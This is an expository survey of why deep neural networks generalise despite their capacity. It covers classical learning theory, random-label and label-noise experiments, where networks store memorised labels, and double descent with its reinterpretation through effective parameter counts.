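# Theories of deep learning beyond classical statistical learning: representation, implicit regularisation and noise fitting

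## What training a network involves and what classical learning theory says about it

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning behind most current artificial intelligence, from image classifiers to chatbots. It uses neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers, from a few thousand in a classroom example to more than a trillion in the largest language models. A training procedure changes those numbers little by little until the function's outputs match a collection of examples. Deep learning theorists try to explain why the trained function usually also gives good answers on examples outside the collection.

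In the 1970s, statisticians explained why simpler methods that do well on their training examples also do well on new ones. A method that chooses from a limited range of functions cannot do much better on its training examples than on new ones. This explanation does not cover neural networks, which are flexible enough to fit even random labels but still predict well on real data.

### Networks, loss and gradient descent

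A network takes in a list of numbers $x$, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, write a network with $L$ layers as

$$f(x;\theta)=\sigma_L\big(W^L\,\sigma_{L-1}(W^{L-1}\cdots\sigma_1(W^1x)\cdots)\big),$$

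where $W^1,\dots,W^L$ are the weight matrices, $\theta$ (the parameters) stands for all of them together, and the $\sigma$'s are the nonlinear functions. A common choice of $\sigma$ is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Without some such step the matrices would multiply out into a single matrix, and the whole network could express only linear functions. The numbers that come out of a middle layer are the network's representation of the input. Engineers fix the architecture, meaning the number of layers, their widths and their connections. Training changes only $\theta$.

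A loss function $\ell$ measures how far an output lies from the right answer $y$. For predicting a quantity it is often the squared difference; for sorting inputs into classes it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. The training loss is the average over the $n$ training examples,

$$\hat L(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),y_i\big).$$

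Gradient descent lowers this average in small steps. The gradient $\nabla\hat L(\theta)$ lists the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter, and each step moves all the parameters a little way downhill. Computing the gradient over millions of examples for every step would be slow, so in practice each step uses a small random subset, a mini-batch $\mathcal B$. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, give the standard rule for this stochastic gradient descent:

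$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal L_{\mathcal B}(\theta_t).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ scales each step, and one full pass through the training data is an epoch. A mini-batch gradient matches the full-data gradient on average but carries random error, so two runs on the same data end with different parameters. The runs also start from different parameters, because initialisation usually draws each weight at random from a normal distribution centred on zero. This is partly because units that began with identical weights would receive identical updates and stay identical.

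In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers know the equations that govern a network's training and can record every weight, activation and gradient during it. They think a theory is hard to develop because the architecture, the data and the update rule interact nonlinearly across an enormous number of dimensions, and because nobody has a simple description of natural data.

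In supervised training, people supply the targets $y$. Each of the 60,000 small photographs in CIFAR-10, a widely used benchmark, has one of ten labels such as "frog" or "truck". In self-supervised training, the target is part of the data itself. A language model receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the target is the token that actually comes next. The text therefore needs no separate labels, and the loss and the updates work as before. One difference that matters for theory is that the start of a sentence rarely determines how it continues, so even a perfect language model would have a loss above zero on new text. Classical theory developed around supervised classification, where its definitions are easiest to follow.

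### Error, and the guarantee from limited capacity

Suppose that all examples, both training and future ones, are independent draws from one fixed but unknown source $\mathcal D$. The training error $L_S(h)$ of a classifier $h$ is the share of the training sample $S$ that it gets wrong. Its true error $L_{\mathcal D}(h)$ is the probability that it gets a fresh example wrong. Researchers can't compute the true error because they don't know $\mathcal D$, so they estimate it with the test error, which is the share of mistakes on examples held back from training. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. A small gap does not mean that a classifier is accurate. If there are only two classes, a classifier with 50% training error and 51% test error has a gap of one percentage point but is no better than guessing at random.

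The classical model of a learning algorithm is empirical risk minimisation, which picks from a class of functions $\mathcal H$ one with the lowest training error:

$$\hat h\in\arg\min_{h\in\mathcal H}L_S(h).$$

For a neural network, $\mathcal H$ contains every function that the architecture can express with some setting of its weights. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, note that the formula leaves two choices open, namely which class to use and which function to take when several tie for the lowest error. Classical theory concentrates on the class and can ignore the tie, because its guarantee covers every function in $\mathcal H$ at once. That guarantee is uniform convergence. A class has it if, for any accuracy $\varepsilon$ and any small failure probability $\delta$, a large enough sample from any source whatever satisfies

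$$\Pr_S\Big[\,|L_S(h)-L_{\mathcal D}(h)|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for all } h\in\mathcal H\,\Big]\ge 1-\delta.$$

The words "for all" do the work. For one classifier, fixed before anyone looks at the data, the training error is like an opinion poll: the chance that it misses the true error by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2n}$. But $\hat h$ is the winner of a contest on this very sample, and winners of large contests tend to owe something to luck. The remedy is to add up the chances of a misleading result over all the contestants. If $\mathcal H$ has $|\mathcal H|$ members, the chance that even one of them misleads is at most $2|\mathcal H|e^{-2\varepsilon^2n}$. Barak (2019), in *Puzzles of modern machine learning*, traces the classical guarantees back to this piece of arithmetic. With a million classifiers, about 3,500 examples suffice to bring every training error within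 five percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence. With a million million classifiers the figure is only about 6,300, since the requirement grows with the logarithm of their number. (Later bounds replace the equal treatment of all functions with a prior, a weighting that someone fixes in advance.)

A network with real-valued weights can express infinitely many functions, so learning theory measures the capacity of the class instead of counting its functions. One such measure, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, is the largest number $d$ of points that the class can label in all $2^d$ possible ways. Straight lines in the plane can separate three suitably placed points in every way but never four, so their VC dimension is three. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that a class of two-way classifiers has uniform convergence exactly when $d$ is finite. The worst-case gap shrinks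 roughly like $\sqrt{d/n}$. For ReLU networks with $p$ parameters and $L$ layers, Bartlett and colleagues report that $d$ can be as large as $pL$, up to logarithmic factors. A network with a million parameters would thus need well over a million examples before the guarantee became informative, yet people routinely train larger networks on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

Rademacher complexity, another measure, makes the connection with noise explicit. It attaches a random sign $\epsilon_i=\pm1$ to each input and asks how closely the best function in the class can match the signs:

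$$R_n(\mathcal H)=\mathbb E\,\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\Big|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\epsilon_i\,h(x_i)\Big|.$$

For functions with outputs $\pm1$, a class that can match every pattern of signs reaches the maximum value of 1. The guarantee is then only that the gap is at most 100%, which is always true.

### Ten noisy points

Curve fitting illustrates the overfitting that the theory is meant to prevent. Suppose the data are ten evenly spaced values of $x$ between 0 and 1, each paired with $\sin(2\pi x)$ plus a little random noise, and polynomials are fitted by least squares. A straight line underfits, because it cannot follow the wave either at the ten points or between them. A cubic follows the wave quite well. A polynomial of degree nine has ten coefficients, so it can pass exactly through all ten points. Its training error is then zero, but it overfits, swinging wildly between the points. In a well-known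 textbook run of the example, the largest coefficient of that curve exceeds a million, because large positive and negative terms must nearly cancel for the curve to fit the noise at every point. With a hundred points, a polynomial of the same degree follows the wave well.

Now imagine repeating the exercise many times with fresh noise. The straight line comes out nearly the same each time, and wrong in the same way: it has high bias. The degree-nine curve is roughly right on average, but any single fit may be far off: it has high variance. For squared error the two add up exactly. If $f$ is the true curve, $\hat f$ the fitted one and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise, the expected error on a new observation at $x$ is

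$$\mathbb E\big(y-\hat f(x)\big)^2=\big(\mathbb E\hat f(x)-f(x)\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}\hat f(x)+\sigma^2.$$

More flexibility lowers bias and raises variance, so test error follows a U-shaped curve as the degree increases. This is the bias-variance trade-off, and the traditional advice is to choose a degree near the bottom of the curve.

Instead of lowering the degree, one can keep all ten coefficients and add a penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ on the size of the coefficient vector $w$, which for networks is called weight decay. In the textbook example, a tiny penalty, with $\lambda$ around fifteen billionths, brings the largest coefficient below one hundred and the curve close to the sine wave. This is explicit regularisation, which accepts a slightly worse fit to the data in exchange for a smoother function. The theory has a matching theorem, in which one splits a rich class of functions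 into subclasses of growing capacity and minimises training error plus a penalty for the capacity of the subclass. The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to overfitting, since the good curve and the bad one both have ten. The textbook plot also stops at degree nine, where there are as many coefficients as data points, while most modern networks have far more parameters than data points.

### How far the theorems reach

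Much of the surprise about deep learning comes from reading too much into the classical results. Uniform convergence guarantees cover every possible source of data, including sources that an adversary designs to defeat the learner. The matching lower bound also concerns the worst case. Bartlett and colleagues explain that for any method that picks from a class of VC dimension $d$, there is some source on which its error exceeds the best in the class by an amount of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. That source need not be the one that produces photographs of frogs and trucks. Low capacity is therefore necessary for a worst-case guarantee but not for success on a particular problem, and Sterkenburg and colleagues state explicitly that a method can predict well where no guarantee exists. The success of large networks contradicts a rule of thumb in statistics textbooks, that a perfect fit to noisy data means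 poor prediction, but it does not contradict any of the theorems.

Capacity is also a property of the class, not of the function that training picks. The counting argument depends only on the number of candidates, so a million jagged functions listed in advance have the same guarantee as a million smooth ones. A class with a short formula can still have high capacity. The family $\operatorname{sign}(\sin wx)$ has a single parameter $w$ but infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough oscillation can produce any pattern of labels on suitable points. The idea that a network predicts well because the particular function it found is simple may be right, but the classical theorems do not support it.

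Suppose the labels are noisy, so that even the best possible classifier errs on a share $q$ of fresh examples. A model that fits its training set perfectly has zero training error and a true error of at least $q$, so the gap between them is at least $q$ however much data there is. A theorem that the gap shrinks to zero as data grows cannot apply to such a model, even if no classifier could predict better.

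### What a theory has to explain

In 1995 the statistician Leo Breiman asked, "Why don't heavily parameterized neural networks overfit the data?" Researchers have since divided this into several separate questions.

One question is why training reaches a low loss at all. A network's loss is not a single bowl with one lowest point, and finding the best weights is NP-hard even when a perfect fit exists, which means no efficient method can do it in every case unless P = NP. Yet gradient descent, a crude local method, routinely gets close to zero training loss. Lavie and colleagues describe two partial answers. Bad local minima seem to be rare in very many dimensions, and there are proofs that gradient descent succeeds for some overparameterised networks. However, real networks also train well when the conditions of those proofs don't hold.

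Networks with equally low training loss can perform very differently on new data. In an example from Barak, an architecture that can fit $20n$ arbitrary labels is given weights that classify $n$ training examples correctly and $19n$ further examples from the same source incorrectly. The network has zero training error but does worse than random guessing on new data. Ordinary training does not produce such weights. Since the training loss does not distinguish them from weights that predict well, the reason training finds a solution that predicts well must lie in the procedure, the architecture and the data.

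Real data sets contain wrong labels. Large networks often fit these labels exactly, and the damage is often slight, unlike the swings of the degree-nine polynomial. A theory should explain when the damage is slight and when it is not. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduces harmless overfitting in simple linear models and argues that decades-old frameworks account for it, so generalisation does not need rethinking. This may well resolve the general puzzle. But a linear model uses features that somebody chose beforehand, so it does not address a fourth question, why the representations that a network builds for one task are useful for others. Classical theory compares errors on a single source of data and has no term for usefulness on other tasks. Barak remarked in 2019 that theorists did not yet know how to state the problem of transfer between tasks.

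As data, parameters or computing power grow, test loss falls along a power law, so each doubling of the resource cuts the reducible part of the loss by about the same factor. Nothing above explains either this regularity or the size of the factor. In April 2026 Simon and colleagues wrote that no framework could reliably predict the exponents across realistic settings, though they noted recent progress. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) had derived the exponent for the case where data is the limiting resource, but not the exponents for model size and computing power. Its formula has no free parameters and uses two measurements of the text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. The formula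 closely matched the curves of GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models that the researchers trained from scratch on the text collections TinyStories and WikiText.

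## Experiments with random and corrupted labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether working image classifiers could fit random labels, which is close to what Rademacher complexity measures. They trained each network once on the correct labels and once on a copy of the data with random labels, keeping the architecture, the optimiser and its settings the same. In the copy, a picture of a dog might have the label "airplane", and it kept that label in every epoch, so the network had something fixed to fit but nothing general to learn.

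They used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10 they trained multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and small versions of two convolutional networks, AlexNet and Inception, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The table shows the networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. "Regularised" means trained with weight decay and data augmentation, in this case random cropping of each image.

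| Network | Parameters | Test, true labels, regularised | Test, true labels, unregularised | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 89.05 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | – | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 81.22 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | – | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
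| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | – | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

All five networks fitted the random labels perfectly or almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on the test images. Training took longer than with true labels, but only by a small constant factor. The loss hardly moved at first and then fell quickly. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels, even though nobody had tuned its settings for random labels.

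The researchers also kept the original labels and corrupted the images. They applied the same rearrangement of pixels to every image, then a different rearrangement to each, and finally replaced the images with Gaussian noise. The networks still reached zero training error. They started to fit the noise images sooner than they fitted random labels on real photographs, perhaps because noise images lie further apart than photographs of the same class and are easier to separate. In a further series, the researchers replaced each label with a random one with probability $p$. The networks fitted the training set exactly at every $p$, and their test error rose steadily with $p$ to 90%, the error rate of random guessing. At intermediate values of $p$, they used the signal left in the labels and memorised the rest.

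Explicit regularisation mattered less than textbooks suggest. On CIFAR-10, weight decay changed test accuracy by less than two percentage points, and random cropping added three to four. The effect was larger on ImageNet, where test accuracy was 77.8% with augmentation, weight decay and dropout (which switches off random units during training), 73.0% with augmentation alone and 59.8% with none of them. That 18-point gain is large in practice, but even without these techniques the network scored far above the 0.1% expected from guessing, so most of its ability to predict does not come from them. Nor did they reliably prevent memorisation. With dropout and weight decay, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.2% of the random labels, although AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10.

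### What the result implies about capacity

That large networks can represent any labelling of a training set is easy to prove. Zhang and colleagues give a two-layer construction with $2n+d$ weights for $n$ inputs of dimension $d$:

$$c(x)=\sum_{j=1}^n w_j\max\{\langle a,x\rangle-b_j,\,0\}.$$

The vector $a$ projects the inputs onto a line, and the thresholds $b_j$ put one bend just before each projected point. The output at the first point then depends only on $w_1$, the output at the second only on $w_1$ and $w_2$, and so on, so one can solve for the weights one at a time to fit any targets. For CIFAR-10 this takes about a hundred thousand weights, far fewer than any network in the table had.

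Classical theory can also be applied to only the functions that gradient descent can reach, which may be a small part of what a network can represent. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) defines this effective capacity as the set of functions that a given training procedure can produce on some data set. If the set were small, training would fail on most random labellings, but in the random-label experiment it succeeded with the ordinary settings. The Rademacher complexity of even the reachable functions must therefore be close to its maximum, where the classical guarantee is empty.

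The comparison also rules out any explanation of generalisation that depends only on the network, the optimiser and the images. These were identical for true and random labels, but the unregularised Inception network had a generalisation gap of 14 points with true labels and 90 points with random ones. An explanation therefore has to refer to the relation between images and labels. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that optimisation works well even when predictions are no better than chance, so a proof that training converges may also reveal nothing about generalisation.

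These experiments don't show that networks fit real data in the same way as noise, or that only networks behave like this. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* repeats the experiment with a Gaussian process, a much older method that puts a probability distribution over functions and updates it on the data. The Gaussian process also fits the noisy CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still predicts reasonably well. Zhang and colleagues republished their paper as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2021). They kept the experiments and their interpretation, and added a survey of later work, which reported that a full mathematical account was still missing.

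### Patterns first, noise later

Arpit and colleagues studied how networks learn during training rather than how they perform at the end. They trained a hundred perceptrons, each from a different random start, for one epoch on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The perceptrons classified some images correctly nearly every time and misclassified others nearly every time. When random noise replaced the images, the examples differed in difficulty no more than chance would produce. Real examples vary in difficulty because they share patterns with one another to different degrees, whereas all examples would be about equally difficult for a procedure that simply stored each one.

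They then randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels. Accuracy on held-out images peaked while the network still had many training labels wrong, and fell as it fitted the rest. Arpit and colleagues measured the complexity of the learned function by the share of images for which a tiny change, at most 0.3 per pixel on a scale of 0 to 255, could alter the predicted class. This share rose steeply as the network moved from fitting real patterns to fitting noise. With suitable settings, dropout hindered memorisation of random labels without lowering accuracy on real data. This is consistent with the ImageNet results above, since a technique can slow memorisation without preventing it.

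Later work has also found that networks learn correct labels before they fit wrong ones. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) gave 10% of CIFAR-10 images a wrong label and trained networks for 50 epochs. The networks reproduced fewer than a fifth of the wrong labels until about epoch 30.

Another of the 2017 findings is now in doubt. Arpit and colleagues reported that noise takes more epochs to fit as the data set grows, which makes sense if examples compete for space in the weights. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, found the reverse for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with random labels. Their fitted curve for the number of passes needed to reach 95% training accuracy is

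$$t_{95}(n)=a+\frac bn,$$

with $a\approx 35$ and $b$ around 75,000. That comes to nearly 60 passes for 3,125 images but only about 36 for 50,000. A pass through the larger set contains sixteen times as many updates, so the total work still goes up roughly tenfold. Even so, each arbitrary label needs fewer presentations when there are more unrelated ones around it, and this also happened with images of pure noise. Attri and Guth don't know why. They ran each configuration only once, and with noise images the advantage disappeared when they raised the batch size and learning rate along with the amount of data. The two studies used different networks and data, so the direction of the effect may depend on such choices.

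### Tolerating noise and reproducing it

If a network learns shared patterns first, it should be able to find them among many wrong labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept the number of correctly labelled examples fixed and added randomly labelled ones. When trained with a hundred random labels for every correct one, a convolutional network still classified more than 90% of MNIST test digits correctly. A deep network reached 85% on CIFAR-10 with ten random labels for every correct one.

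These figures are less surprising given how Rolnick and colleagues produced the noise. They repeated the same images with random labels, so even in the most extreme case each image appeared on average eleven times with its correct label and ten times with each of the other nine. The correct label was still the most frequent, and random labels push the weights in directions that largely cancel within a mini-batch. Larger batches helped, which fits this explanation. The networks also tolerated noise that favoured particular wrong classes, provided that the correct class kept a small lead. They needed more data as the noise increased. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when noisy labels outnumbered them ten to one and about 10,000 at fifty to one.

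Since the same image came with conflicting labels, no network in the main experiments could have reached zero training error. A network that does fit every wrong label behaves differently. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) sorted the CIFAR-10 images into animals and objects and relabelled 30% of the cats as objects, which made only about 3% of all labels wrong. They trained a large convolutional network until it fitted every label, and it then classified roughly 30% of the cats in the test set as objects while classifying other animals mostly correctly. The labels did not identify which animals were cats. The best strategy would have been to classify every cat as an animal, since 70% of the training cats had that label.

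Nakkiran and Bansal call this distributional generalisation. Their conjecture concerns any grouping $L$ of the inputs that the same kind of network could learn from the same number of examples, such as the grouping into cats, dogs and trucks. Within each group, the predictions $f(x)$ on new inputs should have about the same proportions as the training labels $y$:

$$(L(x),f(x))\approx(L(x),y).$$

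They proved it for the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the most similar training example, and found that it holds approximately for convolutional networks, kernel methods and decision trees. It also holds without added noise. An AlexNet trained on ImageNet often confused breeds of dog, but it classified 20.9% of dogs as terriers, close to the true 22.4%. The cat experiment failed with a perceptron, which can't tell cats from dogs well enough, and with a network whose training stopped before it had fitted the wrong labels.

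Much of the tolerance that Rolnick and colleagues saw thus probably depends on not fitting the noise exactly. In the cat experiment exact fitting did real damage, though only to the group that had the wrong labels. (Some linear models can fit noise at almost no cost, under conditions that theorists can state precisely.)

### What training on noise leaves behind

A network trained only on random labels still learns something about the images. *Leveraging Random Label Memorization for Unsupervised Pre-Training* (2018) reports that when the labels were reshuffled partway through training, the network fitted the second set much faster than the first. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, worked out part of the reason. They trained networks on random labels and then continued on different images, with either real or new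 random labels. Training on the new images was usually faster than training from scratch. Fitting noise makes weights larger, which can by itself speed up later training, but the advantage remained when they shrank the weights back to their original size before training on the new images.

Maennel and colleagues begin their explanation with a symmetry argument. Suppose the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, the initial weights favour no direction, and the labels are independent of the inputs. Then only the covariance of the data, which describes how strongly the inputs vary in each direction, distinguishes one direction from another. After training, the first-layer weights must therefore have the same principal directions as the data, whatever the architecture or learning rate. They found that this held approximately for real photographs, where the first layer processes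 small patches. They then built initial filters from the principal directions of the data, one layer at a time, without using random labels. With three layers initialised this way, a small network reached 40% test accuracy after 100 steps, compared with 31% from an ordinary initialisation. The useful information therefore came from the images and not from the memorised labels.

Training on random labels could also do harm. In some settings, units in the later layers became so specialised that they stopped responding to new images, and the second round of training was slower. Wider networks suffered less. Even where training sped up, the final test accuracy on real labels was lower in the main example.

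Networks that have memorised the same noise make very different predictions on new images. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, compared what separately trained networks had learned and summarised the result as "One way to Learn and N ways to Memorize". Attri and Guth trained twenty networks on the same images and random labels, changing only the initial weights. All twenty agreed on the training images, but on test images they became more confident and disagreed more as training went on. Twenty networks trained on true labels mostly agreed on the test images. This is evidence against the idea that memorising networks all give a new image the label of its nearest training image, using some common measure of similarity. Attri and Guth suggest that networks may use no inductive bias at all when they memorise. That seems too strong, because their random-label networks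 still disagreed somewhat less than independent guesses would, and Maennel and colleagues had found regular structure in the first layer.

### Where networks store wrong labels

If memorised labels were stored in one part of a network, engineers might be able to remove them and keep the rest. Several studies suggested that these labels are stored in the last layers. As Maini and colleagues recount, Baldock and colleagues (2021) looked for the earliest layer at which an image's nearest neighbours, measured by internal activations, have the label that the network finally predicts. For mislabelled images, this happened only near the end of the network. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) reached a similar conclusion from the geometry of the activations.

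Maini and colleagues tested the idea by taking a fully trained network and resetting one layer at a time to its weights from an earlier epoch. Resetting the final layers to a point before the network had memorised the wrong labels hardly affected how often it reproduced those labels. In a stricter test, they returned a layer to its random initial weights and retrained it on only the correctly labelled images, with all other layers frozen. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, even though the layer had been retrained without those images. The other layers must therefore have held enough information to produce the wrong labels.

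Next they searched for the smallest set of units whose removal changed the prediction for a given image. For memorised images, removing about five units or channels was often enough, far fewer than for ordinary images, and these units were scattered over many layers. They also trained networks with a modified form of dropout, in which each training image had a few units of its own that were active only when that image came up. Most of the memorisation then occurred in those units. Switching them off after training cut the share of wrong labels the network reproduced on CIFAR-10 from 99% to 3%, with little loss on correctly labelled images. This shows that training can be designed to separate memorised from general components, but not that ordinary training does so.

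Baldock and colleagues measured where a wrong label first becomes readable in the activations, while Maini and colleagues measured which weights the network needs to produce it. A label can become readable only at the end even if many earlier layers contribute to it. The interventions contradict "early layers generalise, late layers memorise" as a claim about where the information is stored, but it may still be right as a description of how representations change from layer to layer.

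### Random labels and rare examples

The design of such experiments affects what they can show. Random labels must sometimes be correct by chance. If an experimenter always picks a wrong class, the label "cat" implies that the picture is not of a cat, and a network can learn from that, as *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* explains. Data augmentation also gives the network something to learn, because two crops of one photograph share a label even when the label is random, which teaches the network that they belong together. Maennel and colleagues left augmentation out for this reason. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) argues that the earlier studies therefore give an incomplete picture, since most practical training uses augmentation.

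A more serious limit is that memorising a random label, such as "truck" for a particular frog, never helps a network classify other images. Memorising an unusual but correctly labelled frog may help it classify the next unusual frog, and if rare cases together make up enough of the data, a network has to memorise some of them to predict as well as possible. Maini and colleagues encountered this difference with their modified dropout. When they switched off the memorising units, the network began to misclassify some correctly labelled images, mostly atypical or ambiguous ones.

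## Experiments that vary model size, data and training time

The random-label experiments changed the labels and mostly kept network size fixed. Researchers who vary the size instead can follow the error curve beyond the textbook's U-shaped plot, which stops where the model has as many parameters as data points.

### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, started with a simplified network whose one hidden layer computes $N$ fixed random features of the input. Least squares sets only the $N$ output weights. When several sets of weights fit the data perfectly, the procedure picks the one with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights). As $N$ grew, test error on MNIST, with 10,000 digits used for training, first followed the familiar U, falling and then rising to a sharp peak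 at $N=10{,}000$. There the model could only just fit every training example and did no better than guessing on new digits. With more features the error fell again, to below the bottom of the U. Belkin and colleagues named this curve double descent and called the size at which training error first reaches zero the interpolation threshold. The degree-nine polynomial is exactly at this threshold.

They explain the second descent by the norm, which also peaked at the threshold and then fell. A larger set of features contains more perfect fits, so the smallest norm among them can be lower, and a low norm here means a smoother function. In a one-dimensional example with ten data points, the norm was about 695 with 40 random features and about 159 with 4,000, and the second curve looked much smoother although both passed through every point. (For linear models, theorists have a formula for the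 peak.)

A network with one hidden layer and all its weights trainable behaved similarly on 4,000 MNIST digits. With ten outputs, it should need about $4{,}000\times10=40{,}000$ parameters, or about 50 hidden units, to fit the data perfectly, and the threshold did fall there. However, the training procedure also changed at the threshold. Each network below it started from the trained weights of a smaller one, while those above it started from random weights. When Belkin and colleagues repeated the experiment with random starts throughout, the results were noisier, but the second descent was still visible.

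Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for the same curve in deep networks. They varied the width of ResNet18, a standard 18-layer convolutional network, and of a smaller five-layer one. Successive blocks had widths $k$, $2k$, $4k$ and $8k$, and the usual ResNet18 has $k=64$. They also varied the width of transformers, the architecture behind language models, trained to translate. In some training sets, a fraction of the labels were wrong. They trained the ResNets for 4,000 epochs, far longer than usual. The table shows where test error had a peak. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes.

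| Data | Network | Wrong labels added | Peak as width grows | Peak as training continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | none | no | no |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 10–20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-10 | Five-layer, stochastic gradient descent | none | no | no |
| CIFAR-10 | Five-layer, stochastic gradient descent | 10–20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | none | yes | no |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 10–20% | yes | yes |
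| German–English translation | Transformer | none | yes | no |

The size of the peak depends heavily on label noise. On clean CIFAR-10, the ResNets' error only levelled off around the threshold, and this plateau grew into a peak as the researchers added wrong labels. On CIFAR-100 and the translation task, a peak appeared as width varied even without added noise, but the peak during training appeared only with added noise in these experiments. Nakkiran and colleagues suspect that the peak depends on a mismatch between the true pattern and the functions a network can easily learn, and that wrong labels are one way to increase this mismatch.

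That second kind of peak extends Arpit and colleagues' finding that held-out accuracy falls while a network fits wrong labels. When a large enough ResNet18 was trained with 20% wrong labels, test error fell, rose as the network began to fit the noise, and then fell again. A medium-sized network that could only just fit the data had a U-shaped test error curve, so stopping early was best. Networks too small to fit the noise kept improving.

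More data can also make a network perform worse. A larger training set needs a larger network to fit it, so the threshold moves to a larger network size, and a network that was well past it may end up at the peak in test error. For some transformer sizes, training on 18,000 sentence pairs gave a higher test loss than training on 4,000.

To put all three versions on one axis, Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective model complexity of a training procedure $T$ as the largest number of examples that it can fit almost perfectly:

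$$\mathrm{EMC}(T)=\max\{\,n : \mathbb E_S\,[\text{training error of } T(S)]\le\varepsilon\,\},\qquad |S|=n.$$

Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that more complexity lowers test error when this number is well below or well above the actual number of examples, and may raise it when the two are close. The measure must depend on the labels and the length of training, as it does, because wrong labels and data augmentation both move the peak in test error. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity do not depend on the true labels or the training procedure, so they cannot be used to locate the peak. The conjecture is imprecise, however, because Nakkiran and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 without a principled reason and cannot say in advance how close the two numbers must be for more complexity to raise test error.

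Few practitioners will see the peak in test error, because stopping training at the best point usually removes it. The experiments matter more for theory, because they show that the traditional advice to stay near the bottom of the U-shaped error curve can be wrong, and that a network that barely fits noisy data performs worse on new data than one that fits it easily.

### Counting the parameters that matter

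Double descent predates deep learning and also occurs in other models. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* traces it back about three decades before Belkin and colleagues and reproduces it in a linear model. Belkin and colleagues also found it in decision trees and in boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small trees. In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) reran these experiments and found that the horizontal axis of the plots combined two ways of adding parameters.

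In their experiments with trees, Belkin and colleagues first added parameters by letting a single tree grow more leaves. Once it could grow no further, they averaged more and more full-grown trees. Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. With more leaves, the error followed a U-shaped curve or fell steadily, and with more trees it fell. The second descent began where the original experiment switched from adding leaves to adding trees. By switching earlier, Curth and colleagues could shift the peak in the error or remove it.

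The random-feature model can grow in two ways, although the smallest-norm rule makes one of them hard to see. Curth and colleagues prove that, with more features than examples, the rule is equivalent to compressing the features into $n$ directions without using the labels, then running ordinary least squares on those directions. Past the threshold, the number of fitted coefficients therefore stays at $n$, and extra features only improve the directions.

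They then replace the raw count with an effective one. In all these methods, a prediction is a weighted sum of training labels, $\hat f(x)=\sum_i s_i(x)\,y_i$. For a set of $m$ inputs $x_1,\dots,x_m$ the effective number of parameters is

$$p_{\text{eff}}=\frac nm\sum_{j=1}^m\lVert s(x_j)\rVert^2 .$$

A method that averages the $k$ nearest of $n$ training labels gives each a weight of $1/k$, and its effective number of parameters is $p_{\text{eff}}=n/k$. This ranges from $n$, when the method copies the single nearest label, to one, when it averages all the labels. When Curth and colleagues computed $p_{\text{eff}}$ on test inputs and plotted error against it, all three double-descent curves became U-shaped. Past the interpolation threshold, larger models smooth over more labels and are simpler by this measure.

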